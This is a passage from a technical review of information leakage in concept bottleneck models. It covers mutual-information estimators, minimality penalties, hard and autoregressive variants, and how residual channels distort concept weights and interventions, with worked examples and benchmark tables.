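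*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* penalises CTL directly. It replaces each score with a Gaussian curve and sums the curves to get a smooth, differentiable estimate of the scores' distribution for training. It also squares the difference between the two information terms instead of setting negative values to zero, which penalises scores that lose task information too.

The width of the curves is 1.06 times the scores' standard deviation, divided by the fifth root of the sample size. For 3,000 scores split evenly between values near 0 and near 1, that is about 0.10. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues hid their artificial code in ranges only 0.05 wide, so this penalty would largely fail to detect it. Kraskov and colleagues made a similar objection to earlier work that used wide curves and found little beyond linear correlation in gene data.

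### Entropies that can be negative

A continuous score does not have an entropy in the ordinary sense. The usual substitute, differential entropy, depends on the score's scale and can be negative. It is 0 bits for a score spread evenly from 0 to 1 and −1 bit for one spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. If half the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.05 and the other half from 0.95 to 1, it is −3.32 bits. For logits spread evenly from −4 to 4, it is 3 bits.

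CTL avoids the problem because it divides by H(y), the entropy of a class label, but ICL divides by √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)). If these are differential entropies and only one is negative, the number under the root is negative. If both are negative, the result looks normal but is meaningless. The formula doesn't correct for this, and its range of 0 to 1 holds only for discrete variables.

Rounding the scores makes them discrete, but the result then depends on the bin width. In the example of scores near 0 and 1, bins of width 0.01 give an entropy of 3.32 bits and bins of width 0.001 give 6.64. If the estimated shared information stayed the same, the finer bins would halve the first term of ICL. Comparing ICL between models therefore requires using the same bins.

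Mutual information between continuous scores can be infinite, for instance when one score is an exact function of the other. A finite estimate then reflects the sample size and the method's settings more than the model.

### Information that a task head cannot use

Applying an invertible function to a variable does not change its mutual information with another variable, so mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. If the ninth decimal place of a "red wing" score encoded the species, the mutual information would include all of that information, though a linear head would need enormous weights to use it.

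Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is using the information. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear heads, and define

I_V(ĉ → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | ĉ)

where H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach, without ĉ in the first term and with it in the second. If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that for more limited families it is usually lower.

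In the earlier example, the score takes the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and y is 1 only at 0.5. The mutual information is 0.918 bits, but the usable information for a linear head is zero because no slope improves its predictions. Processing the score first can make the information usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text, which increases the information a reader can use even though it adds no Shannon information.

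In this view, the classifier-difference method estimates conditional usable information, and choosing XGBoost or a neural network means choosing V. In the XOR example, the linear classifier's estimate of 1 bit is too high for conditional leakage but correct for the extra information a linear head can use. V should match a particular model's task head when the goal is to measure how much leakage that model could exploit, and be as flexible as the data allow when the goal is to detect whether any hidden information exists. Xu and colleagues also prove that data can give reliable estimates of usable information even in high dimensions, which is not true of mutual information in general.

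### What a small sample cannot guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved that any method that guarantees a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence, for every possible distribution, will almost always report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. This is because a sample in which every vector is different looks much the same whether the vectors come from a few times N² possibilities or from vastly more, so a guaranteed bound has to allow for the smaller number.

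For CUB's 11,788 photographs, the limit is 34 bits. The species label has only 7.64 bits of entropy, so the theorem does not prevent measuring how much information scores carry about the species. It matters for information between two large vectors, such as a CEM's concept representations and the image, which could amount to hundreds of bits. The theorem also does not rule out accurate estimators that lack a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating large values as a difference of two losses, which did better than lower-bound methods in their synthetic tests.

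### Checks on an estimate

The estimator can be checked by replacing the concept scores with the concept labels. Every leakage measure is then zero by definition, so any nonzero estimate is estimation error. A trained hard CBM should also have leakage close to zero, but not always exactly zero, because hard scores that are mostly wrong for one species contain some extra information about that species.

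It helps to look at CTL and ICL before negative values are set to zero, because that step removes negative errors but keeps positive ones. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would then average 0.004 even without leakage.

Randomly reassigning the lists of scores among the photographs, while leaving the concept and task labels in place, creates another case in which the true mutual information between the scores and the task is zero. *Collective is different* (2025), a study of how patterns form in groups of cells, uses such a permutation test with the nearest-neighbour estimator. For CTL, the check applies only to I(ĉᵢ; y), because subtracting the label's information would hide a small error. Unlike Park's test with shuffled concept labels, this check does not require retraining the model.

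An estimator that always returned zero would pass both tests, so a third test should check whether an estimator can recover a known amount of leakage. The earlier OR example, whose exact leakage is known, can provide this test if a little noise is added to its scores.

Repeating the estimate and retraining the model show how much each varies. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.098 for a CEM and 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM, but with one training run of each, the difference could be due to chance. Runs with the same settings can also agree and still share the same bias. Repeating the estimate on half the photographs can reveal some of this bias, because an average that changes with the sample size has not yet settled.

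## Limiting a concept's representation to what its label says

Training a concept bottleneck model (CBM) rewards information in a concept representation and never penalizes it. Almudévar and colleagues therefore conclude that the standard CBM has no bottleneck in the technical sense.

### Why concept training does not create a bottleneck

Their argument starts from the concept loss, which rewards a representation ĉⱼ for being sufficient to recover its label cⱼ. This sets a floor on the information in ĉⱼ but no ceiling. Because the encoder sees only the photograph x, the total information splits into two parts:

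I(ĉⱼ; x) = I(ĉⱼ; cⱼ) + I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ)

The first term on the right is the information the representation carries about its label, and the second is all the other information it carries about the photograph. Training with the concept loss increases the first term but does not penalize the second. For the earlier "red wing" score that also identifies the species, the terms are 0.286 and 7.36 bits. A score with terms of 0.286 and 0 bits would predict the label equally well.

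The task loss does depend on the second part, because information about the species lowers the loss. Joint training therefore rewards adding such information, and no term in the objective penalizes it. A representation is minimal only if I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0. Using few scores does not guarantee this, because a single real number can hold any amount of information.

Minimality is stricter than the absence of leakage as the earlier measures define it, and it rules out two of the earlier examples. In the OR example, conditional leakage was zero, but the "red wing" score has 0.5 bits of excess information about the photograph. In the example where two scores jointly encoded an outside bit, concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL) were both zero, but each score has 1 bit of excess information.

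It also rules out ordinary mistakes. A hard score that is wrong for a random 10% of photographs has an excess of 0.469 bits, because photographs with the same label get different scores. The excess therefore doesn't distinguish hidden codes from errors or from reasonable uncertainty about a half-hidden wing.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000 as a way to compress data while keeping what matters for a chosen target. As *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* states it, the method looks for a representation z that minimises

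I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where β sets how much a bit about the target y is worth. In the OR task, let x be the colours of the wing and belly, which together have 2 bits of entropy. With β = 2, storing both colours costs 2 − 2 × 0.811 = 0.378. Storing only the answer costs 0.811 − 2 × 0.811 = −0.811, which is the best result, and storing nothing costs 0. If β were below 1, storing nothing would win.

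For a single concept, the target is the concept label instead of the task label. Substituting the two-part split gives

I(ĉⱼ; x) − β · I(ĉⱼ; cⱼ) = I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) − (β − 1) · I(ĉⱼ; cⱼ)

With β above 1, the objective keeps information about the label and removes excess information. A standard CBM's objective also keeps information about the label, but doesn't remove the excess.

### The minimal concept bottleneck model

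Almudévar and colleagues add the missing half to the training loss. Their minimal CBM minimises

L_y + λ · Σⱼ L_c + γ · Σⱼ I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ)

where γ is the price of excess information. Computing the last term exactly would require the distribution of ĉⱼ over all photographs with the same label, p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ), since

I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) = average over photographs of KL( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The variational form replaces the unknown distribution p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) with a simple one, q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ). This raises the average by KL( p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ), which is never negative, so the result is an upper bound. If training drives the bound to zero, the true excess also goes to zero.

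The bound is simplest when both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance σ². The encoder outputs a mean m(x) and adds noise, q has one centre μ₁ for "present" and another μ₀ for "absent", and the penalty for a photograph is

(m(x) − μ_c)² / (2σ²)

in nats. Every red-winged bird is pulled towards the same point. Suppose half of them have a mean of 2.5 and half a mean of 3.5, with the centre at 3 and σ = 1. The penalty is 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, against a true excess of 0.16 bits.

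This penalty still allows a representation to reflect some uncertainty about the label. If the centres are −3 and 3 and a blurred photograph has an 80% chance of the label "present", the expected penalty is lowest when the representation is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, which lies between the centres. The paper's text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the centres are fixed or learned. If they are learned, the network can reduce the penalty by moving them closer together, and only the other losses counteract this.

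The centres also make interventions less arbitrary. Koh and colleagues had to choose a percentile of the training logits to represent "present". In a minimal CBM, μ₁ is already the typical representation of a bird with the concept, so a correction gives the head a value like those it was trained on and discards little information besides the incorrect concept value.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* penalises CTL instead, which restricts only the information each score carries about the task. That penalty would not remove the outside bit split across two scores, or prevent a "red wing" score from recording an irrelevant background.

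### Experiments with a broader information penalty

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the whole of I(ĉ; x), so increasing β strengthens the penalty on information about the concept as well as on the excess, whereas increasing γ strengthens only the penalty on the excess. A small weight has little effect in either case. One bit of hidden species information can lower the task loss by one bit. At β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, that bit adds only half a bit to the penalty, so hiding it can still lower the total loss. The researchers tried six values of β, found the results inconclusive and settled on 0.5.

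The table shows their results on CUB for the version that estimates the mutual information directly. IntCEM is a variant of the concept embedding model trained with interventions, and OIS is the oracle impurity score, in percent.

| Model | Species accuracy, without → with penalty | OIS, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard CBM, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 |
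| Soft CBM, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.74 → 6.07 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is surprising because the method removes information. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, it rose or fell by at most half a point. On aPY, a more varied collection, the soft joint CBM gained 6 points. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the CUB concepts, the soft CBM's OIS was 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it, so most of the impurity remained.

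These results call for caution, partly because the soft CBM's starting accuracy is about 9 points below what Koh and colleagues reported for a joint CBM on the same dataset. Its OIS of 4.69 and niche impurity score of 66.25 are also identical to the values that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had published for their artificial pure scores, so a replication should recompute them. The researchers also found that ordinary CBMs retained less information about the image than the penalised ones did. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress indiscriminately and lose useful features, but compression alone can hardly explain the gains from a penalty that preserves more image information.

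The intervention results are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes accuracy rising steadily as a user corrects more groups of concepts, but it reports an average accuracy over those corrections of 64.6% for the penalised soft CBM and 54.4% for the ordinary one. If accuracy rose steadily from the 72.6% reached with no corrections, the average could not be lower than 72.6%, unless the figures come from differently trained models.

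### Hard scores and autoregressive prediction

A blunter remedy is to give the head only 0s and 1s. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, describes a hard CBM whose head is trained only on the true concept labels. At test time, the model draws 200 lists of binary concepts from the encoder's probabilities and averages the head's predictions. If "red wing" has a probability of 0.9, about 180 of the lists include it. The encoder's confidence can still affect the answer, but the head was never trained on soft scores, so it cannot have learned to decode them.

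Hardening changes the head's input but not the encoder's output. Almudévar and colleagues measure excess information before hardening, so their results for hard CBMs describe the encoder's output and overstate how much excess information reaches the head.

Hard CBMs lose accuracy even when the concept set is complete, because the encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose a wing is either red or brown and the encoder gives each colour a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two colours independently gives both in a quarter of the samples and neither in another quarter, so half the samples are impossible. Unlike a hard head, a soft head receives the probabilities themselves and can learn what a pair of 0.5s means.

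Havasi and colleagues fix this with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in order and uses the earlier ones as input for each new one:

p(c | x) = Πₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Once a list includes "red wing", the encoder can give "brown wing" a probability near 0. A user's correction also affects concepts drawn earlier. If the user confirms a red wing, the model weights each list by the probability of "red wing" given the concepts drawn before it in that list, so lists that already include "brown wing" get a weight near 0.

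They tested the model on CUB and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a patient's early warning score, from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model got every concept right.

| Model | CUB concepts | CUB species | Hospital concepts | Hospital score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
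| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model's accuracy on CUB and beat all the soft models on the hospital data. Its accuracy rose as users corrected more concepts, while the accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell.

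Leakage does not explain every gap in the table. The soft independent and hard models train their encoders with the same objective, yet their concept accuracy on CUB differs by 20 points, possibly because the hard model trained for 150 epochs and the soft one for 60. The hard models also had a two-layer head on CUB, while the soft ones had a linear head. Because CUB's labels describe species, getting all 112 right amounts to identifying the species. An autoregressive encoder could identify the species early in the list, then predict the remaining labels from what it learned about that species in training.

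Park checked whether passing earlier concepts to later ones opens a new route for leakage, and found no leakage in either of two tests on a model that also captures dependencies between binary concepts. The first test used shuffled labels. The second replaced all the model's own concepts with true labels, which would have lowered accuracy if the head had relied on anything else.

The autoregressive model takes longer to train. On the hospital data, an epoch took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the ordinary hard model. On CUB, the reported times add up to about 4.6 hours of training, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

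### Trees that confine leakage to a few branches

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but restrict where it can affect predictions. Their mixed CBM (also abbreviated MCBM, like the minimal CBM) uses the decision tree described earlier as its head. The tree keeps the extra branches wherever soft scores can split a leaf, so a reader can see which predictions depend on soft scores and which thresholds those predictions use.

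One such branch separates two woodpeckers that the available CUB concepts could not distinguish. It predicts a red-bellied woodpecker if the encoder is less than 70% confident that the breast has a solid pattern. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that the orange dots on many red-bellied birds lower the encoder's confidence. Another branch, for intensive-care patients, is harder to defend because it raises the predicted chance of survival when the encoder is over 90% confident that kidney function is severely impaired. That branch appeared when leaves could contain as few as 30 patients. When the minimum was 50 or 70 patients per leaf, the tree had no leaky branches.

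The table compares task accuracy on handwritten digits described by shape, on CUB with 45 concepts, and on intensive-care records. All models except the unrestricted network use trees. The mixed joint model takes its soft scores from an encoder trained jointly with λ = 0.1.

| Model | Digits | CUB | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Mixed, sequential | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
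| Soft, sequential | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Mixed, joint | 83.2% | 56.6% | 82.6% |
| Unrestricted network | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The extra branches add only 0.4 to 2.4 points with a sequentially trained encoder but 36 points on the digits with a jointly trained one, so confining leakage to certain branches does not keep it small. In a simpler test with only the digits 6, 8 and 9, one leaf's accuracy rose from 45% to 58% with sequential scores, which leaked 0.23 bits, and to 81% with joint scores, which leaked 0.97 bits.

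Training the method takes little compute because all the branches share one encoder, but the tree can become too large for people to read. On the digits, lowering the minimum leaf size from 150 images to 5 raised the sequential model's accuracy from 49.6% to 55.2% and the number of nodes from 147 to 2,455.

### When the concepts do not determine the task

The main objection to minimality is that it must reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. If each representation contains only the information in its label, the head can have no more information about the task than the labels provide. If "red wing" were the only labelled concept in the OR task, no head could exceed 75% accuracy, and neither a better encoder nor a larger γ could recover the missing 0.5 bits about y.

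Almudévar and colleagues' argument implies that the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. A CBM that scores above 75% here must be using information about the belly in its "red wing" concept, so its explanation is wrong for exactly the additional birds it classifies correctly. On this view, the drop in accuracy is a useful sign that the concept list needs another entry.

Annotating another concept may be impossible, however, and the drop in accuracy can be large. With 22 CUB concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga reports 47.6% accuracy for an independently trained CBM and 73.3% for one that allows leakage, and argues for keeping some leakage under certain conditions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions are not enough to make corrections safe. Havasi and colleagues keep the named concepts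 hard and send the missing information through a residual channel of unnamed binary variables, using 100 for CUB. With concepts removed from training, the channel brought the hard model's accuracy up to that of a soft joint CBM.

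## How a residual channel distorts what a concept appears to mean

A residual channel can supply information that the named concepts lack, but it can also repeat information they already carry. The task loss does not determine how to divide this shared information between the concepts and the residual channel, so models with identical predictions can give the same concept very different weights.

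### Identical predictions, different weights

Let c indicate whether a bird has a red wing, and let u indicate a property missing from the concept list, such as a forked tail. c and u are independent, and each equals 1 for half of all birds and 0 for the rest. The target is the number y = 2c + u, so a red wing adds 2 to it. The concept score always equals its label, and the task head is a weighted sum of the score and a single residual number r.

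The network could use the channel for u alone, but r = ac + u would work equally well for any fixed number a. The only head weights that then fit the data exactly are 1 for r and 2 − a for the concept, which give (2 − a)·c + r = 2c + u.

| a | r | Weight of "red wing" | Correlation of c and r | I(c; r) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | u − c | 3 | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0 | u | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | c + u | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
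| 2 | 2c + u | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 3 | 3c + u | −1 | 0.95 | 1 |

All five models predict y perfectly. The weight is also the effect of an intervention that switches c from 0 to 1 and leaves the channel unchanged. A user would conclude that a red wing raises the target by 3, 2 or 1, has no effect on it, or lowers it by 1, depending on which of the five models came out of training.

Mutual information is not enough to identify which of these models a user has. With a = 2 or a = 3, every combination of c and u gives a different r, so r determines c and the mutual information is at its maximum of 1 bit. But one of these models gives the concept no weight and the other gives it a negative weight. The models with weights of 3 and 1 also have the same mutual information, 0.5 bits. Correlation distinguishes all five models because the weight in a linear head depends only on the linear relation between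 c and r.

Trained models show the same ambiguity. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* compares two models with linear heads on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. The model trained with a penalty for relying on the channel had an accuracy of 84.75%, and the model trained without it had 84.94%. For predicting whether a person is young, many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to unlabelled channel units, while the largest in the penalised model belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

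Splitting each prediction exactly into its parts does not resolve the ambiguity. The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits every word's score exactly into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder, but it computes the remainder by subtracting the known and unknown concepts from its internal state. If the vector for a known concept doubled in length, the remainder would change by the opposite amount and the prediction would stay the same. The developers limit this by randomly removing parts of the remainder during training, so the model cannot rely on it to compensate.

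Now suppose the encoder misses a red wing, so the concept score is wrong. If the channel still reflects the true wing colour, correcting the score gives the right answer for any a. But the score and the channel often come from the same layers, so both may be wrong. If the channel also misses the red wing, it contains only u, and the prediction is 2 too low. Correcting the score leaves the prediction too low by a, so the correction halves the error when a = 1, changes nothing when a = 2, and increases the error from 2 to 3 when a = 3.

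### A residual that is independent of the concept

Requiring the channel to be independent of the concept would force a to be 0, and the weight would be correct. This works for a linear head but not for a nonlinear one. Suppose the target is u alone, so wing colour is irrelevant, and the channel contains r = c XOR u. The head recovers the target by computing c XOR r.

| c | u (the target) | r | Prediction | Prediction after switching c |
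|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the wing colour, r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(c; r) = 0. Every prediction is correct, but switching the irrelevant concept reverses them all. Half the predictions rise and half fall, so the average effect of the switch is zero and would not reveal the problem either.

Conditioning on the target reveals this distortion. Once u is known, c and r determine each other, so I(c; r | y) is 1 bit. In the linear example, though, this measure is 0 for every a because y determines c. Each measure therefore detects one kind of distortion and misses the other.

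Verghese and colleagues use an XOR residual to prove that corrections can do harm. Their target is c + bu, and the residual is r = ĉ XOR u, which is independent of the concept score ĉ. The head computes ĉ + b·(ĉ XOR r). Suppose b = 3 and a bird has c = 1 and u = 0, so its target is 1. If the encoder wrongly outputs ĉ = 0, then r = 0 and the prediction is 0, an error of 1. Correcting ĉ to 1 while r stays 0 makes the head also decode u as 1, and the prediction becomes 4, an error of 3. If the encoder is wrong for 10% of birds, correcting all of them raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. The damage grows without bound as b increases.

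### Confounding between photographs and concept labels

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so creates a correlation between them. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) looked for confounders that affect both a photograph and its concept labels. One of their example photographs shows a pelagic cormorant, a dark seabird, but has a green cast and reflections. The annotator marked the bird's back and upper tail as definitely green, though the species' average ratings for green on those parts are only 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder trained on such labels can learn to detect green light instead of green feathers.

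To estimate how common this is, they predicted the original ratings for all 312 CUB attributes from the photograph and, separately, from the species average. The photograph was the better predictor for 112 attributes (not the same as the 112 concepts in the usual CUB list). The ten with the largest gaps were all colours of the back or upper tail, which lighting and surroundings can easily affect. But real differences between birds of the same species would also make the photograph a better predictor, so the count does not measure confounding alone.

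Their remedy comes from economics, where an instrumental variable is one that is related to the quantity of interest but not to the confounder. They use the species label as the instrument, in four steps:

1. Replace each concept label with its expected value given the species, E[c | y], which for CUB is the species average.
2. Train the encoder to predict these averages from photographs.
3. Train the head to predict the species from the encoder's output, averaging over the encoder's uncertainty.
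4. Optionally, fit an unrestricted network to whatever the concepts failed to predict.

On CUB, this raised top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs whose species is among the model's five best guesses) from 39.5% to 49.3%. The rank correlation between predicted concepts and species averages rose from 0.406 to 0.508, but some increase was to be expected because the encoder was trained on those averages. In simulations where the true concepts were known, the ordinary method's bias did not shrink with more data, while the new method came closer to the truth.

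The method assumes that the confounder is independent of the species. Backgrounds in bird photographs often violate this assumption, because gulls appear over water and woodpeckers on trunks. Species averages also erase real differences between individual birds, as Koh and colleagues' majority vote does.

The fourth step matters for residual channels because Bahadori and Heckerman fit the concepts first, which attributes to the concepts everything they can predict. In the linear example, this gives "red wing" its correct weight of 2 and leaves u for the second network. Switching the whole channel off at random during training, as in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, would in principle have the same effect. When the channel is off, a weight of 2 gives the best predictions from c alone, and when it is on, u supplies the rest.

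Adding the second network's output to the concept-based prediction makes the XOR code impossible, because the head cannot combine c with r. Random switching still allows the code, because the head can decode c XOR r when the channel is on, even though it does no better than chance when the channel is off.

The concept's weight is also harder to interpret when the missing property really is correlated with the concept. Suppose u matches c for 90% of birds and y is still 2c + u. Fitting the concept first now gives it a weight of 2.8, because the average of u rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as c goes from 0 to 1. Forcing the channel to be uncorrelated with c gives the same weight, since the channel can then hold only u − 0.8c. A weight of 2.8 correctly describes how much the expected target rises on learning that a wing is red, but it overstates the effect of changing only the wing, which would raise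 the target by 2.

### Decorrelation, whitening and CLUB penalties

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test of whether reducing dependence works in trained networks. During training, the head received the true concept labels and the residual. The task loss could change the residual but not the concept scores, so task information could leak only into the residual. The experiments varied the residual's size from 1 to 64 units and compared an untreated residual with three treatments.

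The decorrelation penalty adds up squared covariances between concepts and residual units:

L = Σ_{i≠j} (Cov_CR)ᵢⱼ²

where (Cov_CR)ᵢⱼ is the covariance between concept i and residual unit j in a batch of images. The printed formula skips the entries with i = j, as one would for the covariance matrix of a single set of variables. Concept 1 and residual unit 1 are different variables, however, so an implementation should penalise those entries too. It should also subtract the means, which the printed covariance omits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies a similar penalty to a model with 8 billion parameters, adjusting only the unknown concepts so that the known ones keep their meaning. Its penalty does not cover the remainder.

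Whitening changes the architecture instead of the loss. It joins the concepts and residual units into one vector X and computes

X′ = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ(X − μ)

where μ is the mean, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, including the concepts with each other. Zabounidis and colleagues approximate this in a few iterations, because complete whitening can destabilise training. The operation also mixes the coordinates. If a concept and a residual unit have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the new concept coordinate is 1.19 times the concept minus 0.40 times the residual.

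Both of these treatments remove only linear dependence. The third penalises mutual information as estimated by CLUB, which can also detect nonlinear dependence.

### Tests with true concepts, random concepts and random residuals

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the models with three interventions: replacing the predicted concepts with the true concept labels, replacing them with the concepts of another randomly chosen image, and replacing the residual with an arbitrary one. If the concept set is complete and the residual channel adds nothing, true concepts should give the same accuracy as in an ordinary CBM, random concepts should reduce accuracy to near chance, and a random residual should not change it. The table gives the accuracies on CUB with species-level labels.

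| Model | No intervention | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM without a channel | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Untreated residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Decorrelation penalty | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| CLUB penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

With an untreated residual, the model lost only 4 points of accuracy when it received another bird's concepts. It was predicting the species almost entirely from the residual channel, even though the concept labels alone determine the species. Giving it the true concepts still raised its accuracy by 14 points, so a user who only changed concepts to their correct values would have thought that the concepts mattered a great deal.

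Whitening and the CLUB penalty both gave an accuracy of 0.96 with true concepts, but their accuracies differed by 41 points with random concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that correct interventions alone cannot show that a model leaks little into its residual channel. Even the CLUB model's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.44 with a random residual, so it still depended on the channel.

Results on the knee x-rays were more mixed. With random concepts, whitening reduced accuracy to 0.38 and the CLUB penalty reduced it to 0.40, close to the ordinary CBM's 0.39. With a random residual, accuracy was 0.56 for the whitened model and 0.66 for the CLUB model. Without any intervention, the CLUB model's accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the model with an untreated residual.

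The concept set for CIFAR-100 was incomplete. The concepts were the 20 broader groups into which the dataset's 100 classes are divided. Each group contains five classes, so predicting the class from the group alone gives at most 20% accuracy.

| Model | No intervention | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM without a channel | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| Untreated residual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
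| Decorrelation penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CLUB penalty | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The two linear treatments made almost no difference with random concepts, and with true concepts whitening did worse than no treatment. The CLUB penalty raised accuracy with true concepts from 0.72 to 0.83 without lowering ordinary accuracy. With random concepts, its accuracy was 0.08, close to the minimum of about 0.05, since a randomly chosen image belongs to the right group about one time in 20.

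A code like the XOR code could also arise naturally here. An ideal residual channel would encode which of the five classes in a group is present, as an index within the group. This index is independent of the group, but its meaning depends on the group. The same value could stand for "tiger" among large carnivores and "rose" among flowers. Changing the group while keeping the residual would then change the prediction from "tiger" to "rose", though nothing in the photograph makes a rose more likely than a tulip. Independence therefore ensures that the group affects the prediction, but not that the effect of changing the group is meaningful.

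Zabounidis and colleagues also trained on CUB's original labels for individual photographs. An ordinary CBM was 47% accurate with its own concept scores and 37% with the true labels. Chance is 0.5%, so the labels help considerably, even though the paper calls these concepts "nonperformant", meaning that the task gains almost nothing from them. The lower accuracy with true labels suggests that the scores carried species information that the noisy labels lack. With an untreated residual channel, random concepts lowered accuracy only from 76% to 74%. The CLUB penalty lowered ordinary accuracy to 73% and accuracy with random concepts to 54%, so here it made the model depend more on unreliable concepts without improving its predictions.

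Random replacement can also mislead. In the earlier XOR example, random concepts would reduce accuracy to chance, 50%, so the model would appear to depend on the concept as it should, although the concept has nothing to do with the target. In the linear example, models with concept weights of 1 and −1 would have the same average squared error under random concepts, because squaring removes the sign. A drop in accuracy shows that the model uses a concept, but not whether it uses it in the right direction.

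### Correlation and mutual information as predictors

Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether a statistic computed from the concepts and the residual could replace interventions, which require true labels and a trained head. They regressed accuracy under true concepts separately on cross-correlation and on CLUB's estimate of mutual information. The table gives r², the share of the variation in accuracy that each measure accounts for, with correlation first and mutual information second.

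| Residual units | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19, 0.10 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.02 | 0.36, 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.11, 0.56 | 0.70, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.13, 0.88 | 0.53, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.03, 0.86 | 0.30, 0.57 | 0.21, 0.54 |
| 32 | 0.00, 0.79 | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.27, 0.60 |
| 64 | – | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.55 |

They conclude that mutual information is a strong predictor except for small residuals, and that correlation is generally weaker. This fits the results on CIFAR-100 and the x-rays. On CUB, however, correlation predicted better at five of the seven residual sizes, and mutual information accounted for only 2% of the variation with two units and 8% with four. Small channels may leave little variation to explain because the treatments have less room to produce different residuals.

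Each regression also seems to rest on few models. Four methods with three training runs each would give 12 points, and at that sample size an r² below about 0.33 is compatible with chance. One of the four methods was trained to minimise the same CLUB estimate that served as the predictor. If that method differs clearly from the others in both accuracy and mutual information, as it does on CIFAR-100, a high r² may mostly reflect that difference.

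### When the channel needs information about the concepts

Removing all dependence between the residual channel and the concepts can also reduce accuracy for no benefit. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* argues that this separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for interpretable predictions. A separated channel can still determine the prediction with information unrelated to any concept. Separation is also unnecessary if the prediction head ignores the channel, because the prediction then depends only on the concepts.

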